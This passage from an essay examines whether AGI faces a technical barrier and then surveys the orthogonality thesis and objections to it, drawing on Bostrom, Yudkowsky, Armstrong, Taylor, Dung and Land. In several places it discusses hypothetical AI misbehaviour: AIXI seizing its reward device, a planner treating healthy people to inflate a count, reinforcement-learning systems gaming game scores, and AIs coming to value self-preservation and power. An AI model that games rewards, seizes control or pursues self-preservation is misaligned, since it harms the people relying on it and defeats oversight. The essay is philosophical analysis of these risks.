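Tests favour tasks with clear answers, but many tasks in ordinary work lack them. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that METR's original tasks all had automatic scoring, involved no other people or agents, and rarely required the model to economise on a limited resource. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

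Companies' records of their own AI use also show much shorter horizons. Naam calculates that models at Google complete 80 per cent of research tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes. His figure for OpenAI is about 16 minutes, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The horizons he extrapolates from METR's tests are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

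Some of that gap comes from how people measure the time. METR timed skilled people who were new to the task, and an expert who already knows the work may be as much as ten times faster. A full tenfold difference would shrink the gaps to about four and three times. Naam also argues that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than forecasters predicted. But employees decide what to delegate, and if they hand over harder work as the models improve, the success rate understates the improvement.

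*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI gives that warning about its own data. Even so, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in the autumn on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of jobs writing code for running and serving models.

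OpenAI's researchers said that people had supplied most of the key ideas behind Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. So spending had not replaced human invention, even though the company's median researcher used about $2,400 worth of AI a day. But the researchers evidently kept having the ideas they needed, which would be surprising if they faced a technical barrier.

### Arguments that a barrier remains

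The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby (2015), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, thought that a barrier had stalled progress towards true AI. His law is that "a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others". He concluded that there is no master algorithm for general intelligence and that adding transistors won't produce one. Evolution made people intelligent by bundling many specialised programs, and engineers would have to do the same. Bundling is difficult because the programs can conflict, as Tooby's terror of falling did with his need to reach a safe place when he was halfway up a cliff.

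Tooby's prediction about hardware has fared badly. One general procedure, training a large network on text and then on problems with checkable answers, has produced systems that translate, write software and do advanced mathematics. His account of how intelligence works may survive, because training could be creating specialised programs inside the network that nobody designed. The unevenness of OpenAI's agents would fit that account. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist Gary Marcus argues that much of the recent progress probably came from joining language models to tools such as code interpreters. That would support Tooby's case for combining different programs, but engineers already know how to attach the tools, so it doesn't imply that a discovery is missing.

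The mathematical argument of Landgrebe and Smith is more ambitious. They hold that no machine will ever match even a crow's general cognitive performance. In simplified form, they argue as follows:

1. AGI would have to be at least about as intelligent as people.
2. The only way to engineer it is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that can predict its behaviour.
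4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system, and the brain and nervous system form one.
5. AGI is therefore impossible.

They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine and add that, if they are right, much of the money going into AI may be wasted. On this view, the argument from lack of desire is badly wrong, because AGI could not be built however much people wanted it.

Recent results weaken the second step most. Developers have trained systems that hold conversations and solve research-level problems, without having a predictive model of anybody's brain. Landgrebe and Smith's argument that machines would not master human language also looks much less plausible than it did in 2022. The third step is doubtful because an artificial brain might behave intelligently without matching what any particular person would do next. Forecasters can similarly simulate a realistic storm even though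 they can't predict a particular one months ahead.

The fourth step could still be true, since none of these results shows that anyone can predict a complex system precisely. No machine has clearly refuted the conclusion either. Landgrebe and Smith require AGI to cope with the world about as well as people do, and models that fall below Epoch's standard for an employee don't obviously meet that requirement.

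The AI researcher Yann LeCun accepts that machines could reach human-level intelligence, but in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026), he calls large language models "not a viable path" to it. The barrier he describes is strictly technical. He has long argued that text contains too little information about the physical world, and that machines will need to learn from richer data such as video to predict the consequences of their actions.

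Progress on ARC-AGI-3 weakens LeCun's case somewhat, because a player has to discover how an unfamiliar environment responds. But a simple game on a screen is much easier to deal with than a cluttered kitchen, and high scores in mathematics are no evidence that a model could find its way around one. LeCun's claim is also about whether language models can reach human level, so steady improvement can't refute it while they remain below that level. If developers reach it by adding other kinds of learning to language models, his opponents will say that known methods were enough, and he may say that the additions were the discovery that had been missing.

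### Chips and power

Limited supplies of chips and electricity could slow AI progress even if it requires no new ideas. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Colossus 2 as the largest operational site, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. If a training run used the whole site, training compute grew fivefold a year, and chips did 40 per cent more work per watt each year, a run of the same duration would need about 43 gigawatts after three years. Developers could spread the work over many sites or train for longer, but they couldn't keep doing this indefinitely.

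A shortage of this kind is not a technical barrier as long as money can remove it, since people know how to build power stations and chip factories. But building them takes time, so even unlimited funds might not prevent a delay. If shortages of power or chips limited compute growth to twofold a year while efficiency still improved threefold, the combined gain would fall from 15-fold a year to sixfold. On a logarithmic scale, progress would be about a third slower. The actual slowdown would probably be greater, because researchers would have less compute for finding ways to improve efficiency.

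METR saw no sign at Anthropic of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, Infobae reports, but its view changed several times during the investigation and it had no confidence in the conclusion. Mother Jones reports that recent progress depended on huge amounts of money and computing power that may not continue. If investors lost interest while larger runs were still producing better systems, the obstacle would be a lack of desire, but if they withdrew because those improvements had stopped, their loss of interest would be a symptom of a technical barrier.

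## What the orthogonality thesis says and why it is believed

If the orthogonality thesis is right, nobody can count on a sufficiently intelligent AI system to work out which aims are worthwhile and adopt them, although it is natural to guess that it would. More money, chips and discoveries may make AI systems more capable without improving their aims.

### Bostrom's statements

In 2012 Bostrom described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Orthogonal axes are at right angles, like those of a map, where how far north a town is doesn't determine how far east it is. He restated the thesis as the claim that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal.

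When Bostrom repeated the thesis in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he kept the restatement but dropped the phrase about varying freely. In *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), the writer Lincoln Cannon noted that Bostrom had allowed for "some weak constraints" on the possible combinations in 2012, but no longer called them weak in 2014.

The shorter wording fits Bostrom's arguments better. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals can exist, whereas "freely vary" could suggest an agent that drifts from goal to goal. The thesis would also make just as much sense if goals formed a long, unordered list, so it doesn't depend on whether they lie along an axis, which Müller and Cannon (2021) doubt in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*.

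The exceptions stayed the same. A very simple agent may be unable to hold a very complex goal, because the goal takes up memory and counts as the agent's goal only if it guides the agent's decisions. A thermostat can hold a target temperature, but not a goal as complex as a fair divorce settlement. Bostrom's other exception is a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid, since it may not stay intelligent for long.

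Lincoln Cannon objects that these exceptions defeat the thesis. He has a point if the thesis is taken strictly. An agent with n bits of memory can store at most 2^n goals, and the number of describable goals is unlimited, so any agent is too small for nearly all of them. But the goals this excludes are enormously complicated. People who worry about AI usually imagine a powerful system with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, and neither exception rules out such a system. Cannon also accepts that final goals could vary far more among possible minds than people's experience of one another suggests.

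The thesis is about intelligence, not rationality, which some philosophers take to include having sensible aims. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because his argument requires only that such a man could be excellent at prediction and planning, including planning for his pain to fall on Tuesdays.

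### Beliefs and ends

The least rigorous argument for the thesis is that there are so many possible minds. Bostrom points out that human minds form a small cluster among them, since even very different people have nearly identical brains. Yudkowsky adds that if it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and a claim that no mind has some property must hold for every one of them. He concedes that this argument would work for almost any property. It is a good reason not to assume that an AI would resemble a person, but a huge space of minds can still lack a particular combination of intelligence and goals, just as there are infinitely many whole numbers above two but none that is both even and prime.

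The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume supplied a more specific argument. He held that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. The belief that it will rain sends a walker back for her umbrella only if she wants to stay dry, and a gardener in a drought may hear the same forecast with delight. Applied to AI, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Adopting a final goal takes a desire, not just a belief.
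2. Greater intelligence gives an agent better beliefs and better inferences from them.
3. Greater intelligence therefore doesn't, by itself, give an agent a new final goal.

Bostrom uses this conclusion only to rule out one way intelligence might determine goals. Intelligence and goals could still be linked in some other way, for instance through the methods people have to use to build intelligent systems.

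Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume's view, which philosophers dispute. Even if some beliefs motivate on their own, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. It might become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Or it might work in such an alien way that it has nothing resembling human beliefs and desires. John Danaher, in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), thinks the second possibility would be hard to refute, but he has trouble imagining an AI with nothing like a belief or desire.

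Yudkowsky takes Hume's distinction further. Someone can work out how many paperclips a plan would produce, and which plan would produce the most, without any view on whether paperclips are worth having, because these are questions of fact. A machine could consist entirely of parts that answer such questions and carry out the plan that produces the most paperclips. It would have no mistaken opinion about the value of paperclips that anyone could correct.

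### A planner with a replaceable goal

Bostrom's own version of the design argument is that an intelligent search for the best plan can serve any goal. A planner of this kind has a model that predicts the results of each plan, a scoring rule that turns those results into a number, and a search that looks for the plan with the highest score. Suppose such a planner runs both a factory and a clinic, and has three plans to choose from:

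| Plan | Paperclips made | Patients treated | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 100 |

If the scoring rule counts paperclips, the planner picks A. If the rule counts patients, it picks C, and if the rule adds the two numbers, it picks B. The planner makes the same predictions and runs the same search each time.

Other mixtures are just as easy to set up and score. If one treated patient is worth w paperclips, the scores are 100 for A, 60 + 60w for B and 100w for C. The planner picks A when w is below 2/3, B when w is between 2/3 and 3/2, and C when w is above 3/2.

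Extra capability doesn't change the scoring rule either. If a better model shows that B would treat 130 patients, not 60, the planner that counts patients switches from C to B because B now scores higher under the same rule. The planner that counts paperclips stays with A.

Because plans have uncertain results, the usual method is to weight the score of each possible result by its probability and choose the plan with the highest average. Economists call this maximising expected utility. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that this method is compatible with any ranking of outcomes.

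The example assumes that goals and predictions are separate parts, so that an engineer can replace one without changing the other. A programmer can write a planner that way by hand, but a trained neural network has no labelled part for its goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that the separation is only an assumption, because what a living thing learns depends on what it needs. But the thesis, as Yudkowsky states it, requires only that at least one possible agent combine high intelligence with the goal in question, so it can be true even if some designs don't have separable parts.

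Language models already work a little like the planner when developers embed them in larger systems. In the systems Tarsney describes, a person supplies an objective in ordinary language, the model draws up a plan, and the system carries it out. The same model can plan a wedding or a warehouse. But companies also train their models to refuse some requests, so the objective a person types is not the only thing that guides the system.

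### Armstrong's three steps

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's, tries to extend the argument to systems that people might build. He begins by conceding that the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, and goals so complicated that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to work out each time it checks. For the remaining goals, he defends the thesis first for agents that exist only in theory, then for human-level AI that people could build, and finally for superintelligent AI.

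His main theoretical agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI is a mathematical definition, not a working program. It receives observations and a numerical reward, and it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. Each environment ν has a weight w(ν), usually larger for simpler programs, and environments that predict the observations badly lose weight. AIXI follows whichever policy π has the highest value of

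V(π) = Σ w(ν) × V(π, ν)

Here V(π, ν) is the total reward AIXI expects from π in environment ν, with later rewards usually counting for less. No computer can do this calculation exactly, because it covers infinitely many programs, including some that never finish running. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless treats universal AI of this kind as the endpoint of the scale of machine intelligence.

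Armstrong argues that a designer can turn any measurable goal into a reward, and AIXI will maximise whatever reward it receives. A supremely intelligent agent could therefore pursue any measurable goal. He calls AIXI the best theoretical agent of its kind, which is slightly too strong. AIXI does best on a weighted average across environments, but according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), badly chosen weights can prevent it from ever coming to act optimally in its actual environment.

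A more serious difficulty is that AIXI's final goal is always the reward. If an engineer rewards it for making paperclips, it will make them only while that is the best way to get rewarded, and seizing the device that issues the rewards might work better. Yudkowsky likewise notes that a computable version of AIXI can pursue only goals that are functions of its own sensory data.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) removes part of this restriction by replacing the reward with a score for the agent's whole history of actions and observations. It proves that an optimal policy exists for any continuous scoring rule, roughly one where events far enough in the future make hardly any difference to the score. But two histories that look identical to the agent still get the same score, even if one contains real paperclips and the other only a photograph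 of them held up to the camera.

Armstrong's other theoretical agent avoids the problem. He imagines a computer outside the universe, modelled on the all-knowing demon of the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It calculates future events and advises an obedient agent inside the universe. Because it predicts the world itself and not just what the agent will observe, it can give advice about actual paperclips.

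Armstrong moves from theory to what could physically exist by imagining an ideal agent that designs a smaller one, which fits in our world and serves the same goal. If the ideal agent can succeed, a real agent with that goal is possible. Anyone who thinks no real agent could have certain goals has to claim that the ideal designer would fail to build one, and so would a highly motivated human society with a million years and huge resources. That is a strong claim, but the argument doesn't quite refute it, because someone who thinks no efficient agent could have a certain goal will expect the ideal designer to fail too.

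Armstrong assumes that people can build human-level AI, and argues that they could then give it almost any goal. A digital copy of someone's brain would have that person's goals, and humanity has included saints, serial killers, firefighters and conceptual artists. People's instrumental goals vary even more widely, since a man with a gun to his head might put all his intelligence into filing papers or walking dogs. Armstrong suggests building a similar threat into the machine, so that one part measures progress towards the chosen goal and punishes or erases the rest if it falls short.

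Whether this works depends on what it means to have a goal. By Armstrong's informal definition, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions, and the combined machine could meet this definition. But the threatened part's only goal is still survival, and if it found a way to disarm the gunman, it would stop filing papers. A copied brain doesn't have this weakness, though copying alone covers only goals that people have had.

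Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable when applied to superintelligence. People would have to create a superintelligence through some process, such as repeated self-improvement, and that process might not be able to produce one with every possible goal. He uses "incompleteness" for the case where large categories of goals can't be produced, and "convergence" for the case where every superintelligence that people design ends up with one of a small set of goals.

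Armstrong argues against convergence by pointing out that the builders would try to prevent it. A designer who wants paperclips has good reason to make sure that the machine has the same goal, and a paperclip-making machine that is improving itself has good reason to keep that goal. Convergence would have to defeat all such efforts, even by builders who expected it. Showing that superintelligent machines would not have the goals their builders intended would not prove convergence, because mistakes could make the machines' goals more varied rather than more alike. He admits that his argument is weaker against incompleteness.

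He also argues from the possibility of an oracle, a superintelligent system that answers questions accurately. If people can build one, they can connect it to a human-level AI with any goal. The AI asks the oracle what each possible action would lead to and takes the one that best serves its goal, so the pair works like the planner, with the oracle as its model. But a human-level AI might think of only human-level plans. To get superintelligent results, it would have to be able to ask the oracle for plans as well as predictions.

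Armstrong concludes that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on the final goals of systems that people could build, though he doesn't claim to have proved the thesis for them. He makes a good case for goals that people have had or could easily measure. His case is weaker for superintelligence, because it depends on how people would create one, and nobody has done so.

### The strong form

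The ordinary form of the thesis is only that a highly intelligent agent with a strange goal can exist. Yudkowsky also defends strong orthogonality, the claim that a strange goal adds no difficulty to designing an agent beyond the difficulty of computing the goal. Suppose a superintelligence that loves paperclips is possible, but needs a thousand times as much computing power as an equally intelligent one that loves people. The ordinary form would be true, but the strong form would be false. The paperclip maximiser might never matter in practice, because its rivals could outthink it on the same hardware.

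Yudkowsky imagines aliens who offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People could readily work out how to make a great many, and they would not neglect basic needs such as eating. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same problems, so it should need no extra intelligence or unusual blind spots.

*Orthogonality*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the argument with the example of a woman who has to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed her family. She works out how to make them even though cubes are boring. The same calculations could directly control the actions of another mind, one with no family to feed.

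A goal would count against strong orthogonality if people could achieve it for pay but no equally capable agent could have it as its final goal. For example, a machine might be able to keep paperclips as its final goal only if some defect prevented it from noticing that they were pointless, and the same defect might make it a worse engineer. Yudkowsky says it would also contradict the claim if agents had special trouble keeping strange goals as they rewrote themselves. Impossible goals don't count against it. No payment would enable people to make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, so a machine's inability to do so is not evidence against strong orthogonality.

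According to Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considers it a serious possibility, though not the most likely one, that only some goals can remain stable in a powerful system that reflects on itself, and that these may not include goals that are good for people. One possible reason is that only goals defined by what the system senses can get adequate supervision when it retrains itself. Orthogonality would then fail in a way that makes AI more dangerous.

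### What the thesis leaves open

The thesis doesn't settle whether highly capable AI is easy to build or whether anyone wants it. Armstrong assumes that human-level AI is possible, and says that the thesis would otherwise have no useful content. The paperclip maximiser is an example of an AI that could exist, even if no company would ever order one.

Even if an AI could have any goal, some goals are more likely than others. Armstrong expects the first AIs to come from particular teams that use particular methods and aim at a narrow range of goals. *Orthogonality* adds that any method of making AI will make some preferences easier to instil than others. Tarsney models agents with randomly generated goals to represent ignorance about what an agent wants, not to predict what developers will produce. Concluding that hostile AI is likely, and not just possible, takes further evidence, and *A tale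 of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises the slide from one claim to the other.

The orthogonality thesis also doesn't imply that attempts to steer AI must fail. Tarsney treats the difficulty of alignment as a separate premise in the argument that AI is dangerous, and says it is unclear whether alignment will be hard.

Bostrom adds that a superintelligence could have almost any goal and still be predictable. If its designers know how to give it a stable goal, observers can expect it to pursue that goal. A superintelligence that began as a copy of a person may also keep some of that person's motives.

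Yudkowsky says that the thesis implies nothing about which goals are justified. The cube-making machine in *Orthogonality* could get top marks in an ethics exam. It would know which action was morally best but would choose the one that produced the most cubes. Müller and Cannon take the thesis to mean that any goal is as good as any other, which goes beyond what Bostrom claims.

As Yudkowsky points out, the thesis implies that a benevolent superintelligence is possible, though people often cite it as bad news. If the thesis were false, a benevolent superintelligence might be impossible, for instance because every advanced AI would come to care only about its own survival.

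Bostrom accepts that deliberate effort might produce a superintelligence that values human welfare, but he thinks it is probably technically easier to build one whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. A programmer can specify the digits exactly in a few lines. A count of treated patients is nearly as simple to specify, but a planner that maximised it might start treating people who were never ill.

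## Objections that intelligence shapes goals

According to the orthogonality thesis, a planner that treats healthy people to raise its count of patients need not stop as it becomes more intelligent, because treating them gets the highest score. Most people would consider this behavior stupid. Critics of the thesis have argued that intelligence does shape goals, appealing to moral truth, the way concepts change as an agent learns, the drawbacks of keeping goals separate from abilities, and competition between agents.

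### Moral truth

Moral realists believe that there are objective moral truths, which hold whatever anyone thinks about them. A moral realist can argue like this:

1. Some things are objectively worth pursuing, and others are not.
2. A good enough reasoner would find out which.
3. A fully rational agent pursues what it knows to be worth pursuing.
4. A superintelligence would therefore give up paperclips for something better.

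*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, an essay by a moral realist, defends this argument. The essayist thinks that imagining a brilliant paperclip maximiser proves little. We can just as easily imagine a machine that reasons well about everything except evolution, which it denies, but nobody expects to end up with one, because skill at weighing evidence carries over to biology. An AI capable of taking over the world would have mastered calculus and logic, and the essayist expects it to work out moral facts too. On this view, Parfit's man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays would care about it if he were fully rational, because he would see that the day of the week makes no difference.

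The essayist is 85 per cent confident in moral realism but gives the orthogonality thesis about even odds. Assuming that only moral truth could make the thesis false, those figures imply about a 59 per cent chance (0.5 divided by 0.85) that a superintelligence would discover moral truths and act on them, if they exist.

The essayist also offers a wager to strengthen the case, arguing that if realism is false, nothing matters, so people lose nothing by assuming that it is true. The essayist gives this reasoning a 50 per cent chance of being right and concludes that realism is 92.5 per cent likely. But a wager can only give people a reason to act as if realism were true. It isn't evidence for realism, so it doesn't make realism more likely.

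In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains why he doesn't fully accept Yudkowsky's scenario of an AI that destroys humanity. He objects that anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis in practice can't regard education and knowledge as "instruments for moral betterment". He also observes that the professors who became Nazis were mostly mediocre, with a few exceptions such as the physicist Werner Heisenberg. He admits that a machine could master moral philosophy without ever using it to question its goal of making paperclips, but denies that this is trivially true. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a later post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book of the same name, he wrote that he had failed to see as far ahead as they had and ought to update his views. He also announced a debate with Soares about the thesis.

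One commenter on the essay gave a good answer to Aaronson's point about education, arguing that knowledge improves people who already have moral goals. A child who learns that stealing hurts the victim may stop because she never wanted to hurt anyone, but the same lesson would leave a psychopath unmoved. A dim paperclip maximiser could likewise learn from a clever one how to make more paperclips. So Aaronson can be right about people but wrong about machines, which may lack the concern for others that lets education improve people.

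The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, generalises this answer by separating moral understanding from moral motivation. Like the cube-making machine with top marks in ethics, a superintelligence might know what is right and not care. It could reconsider its final goal, but it would need a motive to do so. If it wants only paperclips, switching goals would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to keep its goal.

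People sometimes revise what they live for. Dung suggests that their real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up. Hunger strikers are a possible counterexample, although they may be serving another goal they care about more. He also suggests that humans and machines may differ in this respect, because training can set a machine's goals by a process unrelated to its reasoning.

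Critics have argued that knowing and caring are connected. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths and proposes that learning to respond properly to evidence and learning to respond properly to ethical considerations depend on each other. If so, engineers could not easily remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging the rest of its intelligence. Dung replies that this concerns abilities, not goals. That reply is inadequate if responding to someone's pain includes being moved by it, which is how most people would understand the phrase. But Railton's evidence comes from humans, and he doesn't claim that every superintelligence must be moral.

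Olle Häggström's argument, which Dung also examines, uses moral internalism to connect moral knowledge to motivation. In its strong form, this view holds that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. If the view is correct and there are moral truths, a superintelligence that knows them will have some motivation to act on them.

In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the same people answered both questions, between 7 and 41 per cent held both views. The figure would be about 27 per cent if the two views were unrelated, but Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists. Many internalists also hold only the weaker view that moral judgements motivate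 people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. That view might not apply to a machine, which might be neither.

Dung argues that even strong internalism would not rule out a dangerous superintelligence. An internalist can accept that a professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and have no inclination to follow it, but would say that he isn't making genuine moral judgements when he uses words such as "ought". In the same way, a superintelligence might say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. According to the internalist, it did not sincerely judge that killing was wrong.

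To refute the thesis, a realist needs moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would recognise and care about, whatever it cared about before. Another commenter on the essay compares morality to geometry. Euclid's assumptions about parallel lines seemed self-evident for some two thousand years, until mathematicians found consistent geometries without them. Similarly, a mind that began with different assumptions about what matters might reason flawlessly and never reach human morality. The realist can answer that some starting points are mistaken, but must then explain how intelligence alone would reveal the mistake. The essay's comparison with evolution doesn't explain this, because fossils are evidence for anyone who wants to predict the world, and no comparable evidence gives a paperclip maximiser a reason to want something else. The objection is still right that greater intelligence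 can improve an agent that already cares about others.

### Concepts that change with learning

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, makes an objection that doesn't depend on moral truth:

1. An agent's goals are about things as it conceives of them.
2. As it becomes more intelligent, it replaces its concepts with more accurate ones.
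3. Many old goals have no exact equivalent in the new concepts.
4. Its goals will therefore tend to change as it becomes more intelligent.

For centuries collectors took jade to be a single kind of stone, but in the nineteenth century a chemist found that the name covered two different minerals. A machine with the goal of collecting jade would have to decide whether to collect one or both, and neither chemistry nor the original goal settles the question. Taylor expects the paperclip to cause similar trouble, because it is a natural category for a mind about as intelligent as a person but an odd one for a mind that describes the world in terms of fundamental physics.

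Taylor calls her view the obliqueness thesis. Goals would be orthogonal to intelligence if learning didn't change them, and "diagonal" if they all converged as intelligence increased. Taylor thinks that learning changes goals without making them all the same. She guesses that the true relationship is only about three degrees away from diagonal, though she isn't sure what the number would measure.

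Taylor also argues that we can't cleanly separate an agent's goals from its beliefs by watching what it does. Suppose one woman thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a flood that would cost her £10,000. Her neighbour thinks the chance is 1 per cent but minds flooding much more and puts the loss at £100,000. Each has an expected loss of £1,000 and will pay up to that much for a barrier, so they make the same choice even though the first has gloomier beliefs and the second has stronger preferences. If beliefs change with learning, and the line between beliefs and goals is partly arbitrary, it would be surprising if goals alone stayed fixed.

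Taylor models how goals might change on logical induction, a procedure for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Many small programs bet on the statements, and the market prices serve as the probabilities. Proofs eventually settle some bets. Statements that can be neither proved nor disproved may end up with different prices in different markets, but their prices still change along the way as each market brings them into line with related statements. Taylor expects goals to change in a similar way, without necessarily converging.

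The flood example shows only that an observer can't separate beliefs from goals by watching choices. A friend could still find out which woman feared the flood more by asking each of them how likely she thought it was. The example applies better to trained networks than to a hand-written planner, whose scoring rule is easy to find.

Also, not every goal depends on concepts that learning will overturn. Jewellers wanted gold before chemists knew that its atoms have 79 protons, and still wanted it afterwards. The discovery only gave them a more exact way to tell gold from imitations. The goal of calculating the digits of pi is even more stable, because no discovery in physics could change the digits. And a machine that cared about jade would have a reason to choose the new definition closest to its old one.

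Taylor has another argument that high intelligence excludes some preferences. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea will pay a penny for each exchange, and after three exchanges will have the original drink and three fewer pennies. A very intelligent agent would presumably notice the loss and stop. This does limit the form of an agent's preferences, but not their content, since an agent can rank outcomes by the number of paperclips in them without any such cycle.

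Taylor's argument therefore doesn't refute the ordinary thesis, since it still allows a superintelligence to have many strange goals. Her objection is stronger against the idea that a machine's knowledge could change completely while its goal stayed exactly the same. How much the goal would change depends on what it is about. Human welfare is more like jade than gold, because people already disagree about what it includes, and new technology keeps producing cases nobody had considered.

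### The cost of a replaceable goal

An AI researcher who blogs as Beren raises an engineering objection in *Orthogonality is expensive*. He distinguishes being able to design a machine for any goal from being able to switch a running machine from one goal to another, and his objection concerns switching. He argues that a machine that can switch to any goal has to keep its knowledge, planning and goal separate, which is so inefficient that developers will usually mix them.

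Much reinforcement learning produces systems that learn directly which action to take, or how good each situation is, without searching through plans. This makes them fast, but what they have learned for one reward may be useless for another. They are like a delivery driver who knows her usual round so well that she doesn't need a map, but who would be lost in a strange town. A driver who plans every trip from a map can deliver anywhere, but has to work out each route first.

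An example with invented numbers shows when each design uses less compute. Suppose a planner considers ten options at each of six steps, so it examines a million plans before every decision. Training a system to choose directly takes as much compute as examining a billion plans, but each choice then takes almost none. After a thousand decisions, the trained system has used less compute in total, including training. If its owner changes the goal every hundred decisions and has to retrain it each time, the planner uses a tenth as much compute.

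A machine ready for any goal also has to learn about everything that might matter to some goal, whereas a system trained on one reward can ignore whatever doesn't affect it. Beren describes this as a trade-off between flexibility and efficiency. He places people and today's powerful networks somewhere in between, with goals and abilities that are partly separate.

The thesis is about design, as several commenters on the post pointed out, so the objection doesn't weaken it. Specialising saves as many resources for a machine that can only make paperclips as for one that can only treat patients. The ability to change goals takes extra resources, and a superintelligence with a strange goal doesn't need it.

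Dung thinks reinforcement learning already provides some evidence that goals and abilities are independent, at least if a system's goals are just patterns in its behaviour. Developers can train a system to do very well on more or less any reward, including one as simple as the score in a video game. Some systems have learned to collect points without playing the game as its designers intended, for instance by moving in circles indefinitely, which is a skilful way to pursue a goal that no one would defend.

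Dung says the reward must not be too rare, a limit that is relevant to Beren's argument. A system rewarded only for completing a working steel mill would almost certainly never earn a reward by trial and error, so it would have nothing to learn from. Dung also leaves open whether just any reward could teach a system the wide range of abilities that a superintelligence needs. A reward based on the number of paperclips, for example, may be a poor way to teach law or medicine.

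Developers can avoid part of this problem by teaching the abilities before they settle the goal. Language models learn a great deal from predicting text, and one commenter on Beren's post noted that they can then take on almost any goal that a person might plausibly have. They also switch easily between goals of this kind. The objection then holds only as a prediction about ordinary engineering, that goals and abilities will probably be linked in the systems people build and that some goals will be harder to train for than others.

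### Selection for intelligence

Taylor's argument implies that goals change with intelligence, and the philosopher Nick Land thinks he knows what they change towards. He thinks the only ultimate ends are self-preservation, gathering resources and improving one's own abilities, which most writers regard as means to other ends. For Land, the greatest of these ultimate ends is the growth of intelligence itself. In his view, every final goal that evolution has produced is an exaggeration of something that began as a means.

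Land illustrates this by changing a thought experiment in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill. In Land's version, the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but it would also affect his values in ways he can't foresee and could judge properly only after taking it. Land sides with taking the pill, and expects minds that refuse it to lose out to minds that don't. But Gandhi could still reasonably refuse, because he may care more about non-violence than about being intelligent. The prediction that he would lose out is the only part of the argument that bears on what future machines will want, and it depends on there being rivals.

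Urbanomic's *Artificial Will*, a book excerpt, draws on Friedrich Nietzsche to reach a similar conclusion. An agent can pursue an end only through means such as creativity, resources and better thinking. The excerpt concludes that every intelligent system has a fundamental drive to acquire those means, and that acquiring them is the true end of intelligence. This doesn't follow, because something nearly everyone has to do, such as filing tax returns, can still be only a means to other ends.

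A 2026 post, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, builds on Land but relies on competition:

1. AI systems that improve themselves and compete will undergo something like natural selection.
2. Keeping a thin goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, uses up effort.
3. A system that values intelligence and freedom of action for their own sake avoids that cost.
4. In the long run, systems of that kind will therefore tend to win.

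The post accepts that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is logically possible and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality with it, but questions whether such a narrow goal would last. The system would have to keep its concept of a paperclip through every revolution in its understanding of physics, and go on caring about paperclips after learning that it did so only because of an accident of training. It would also have to refuse changes to itself that would make it more adaptable, while fighting off rivals with no attachment to paperclips.

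The standard reply is that a paperclip maximiser can pursue intelligence just as hard as its rivals, because intelligence would help it make more paperclips. It could put off making any until it had beaten them. The author accepts that such a system would act like its rivals for a while, but thinks the extra work of translating between physics and paperclips would eventually put it at a disadvantage.

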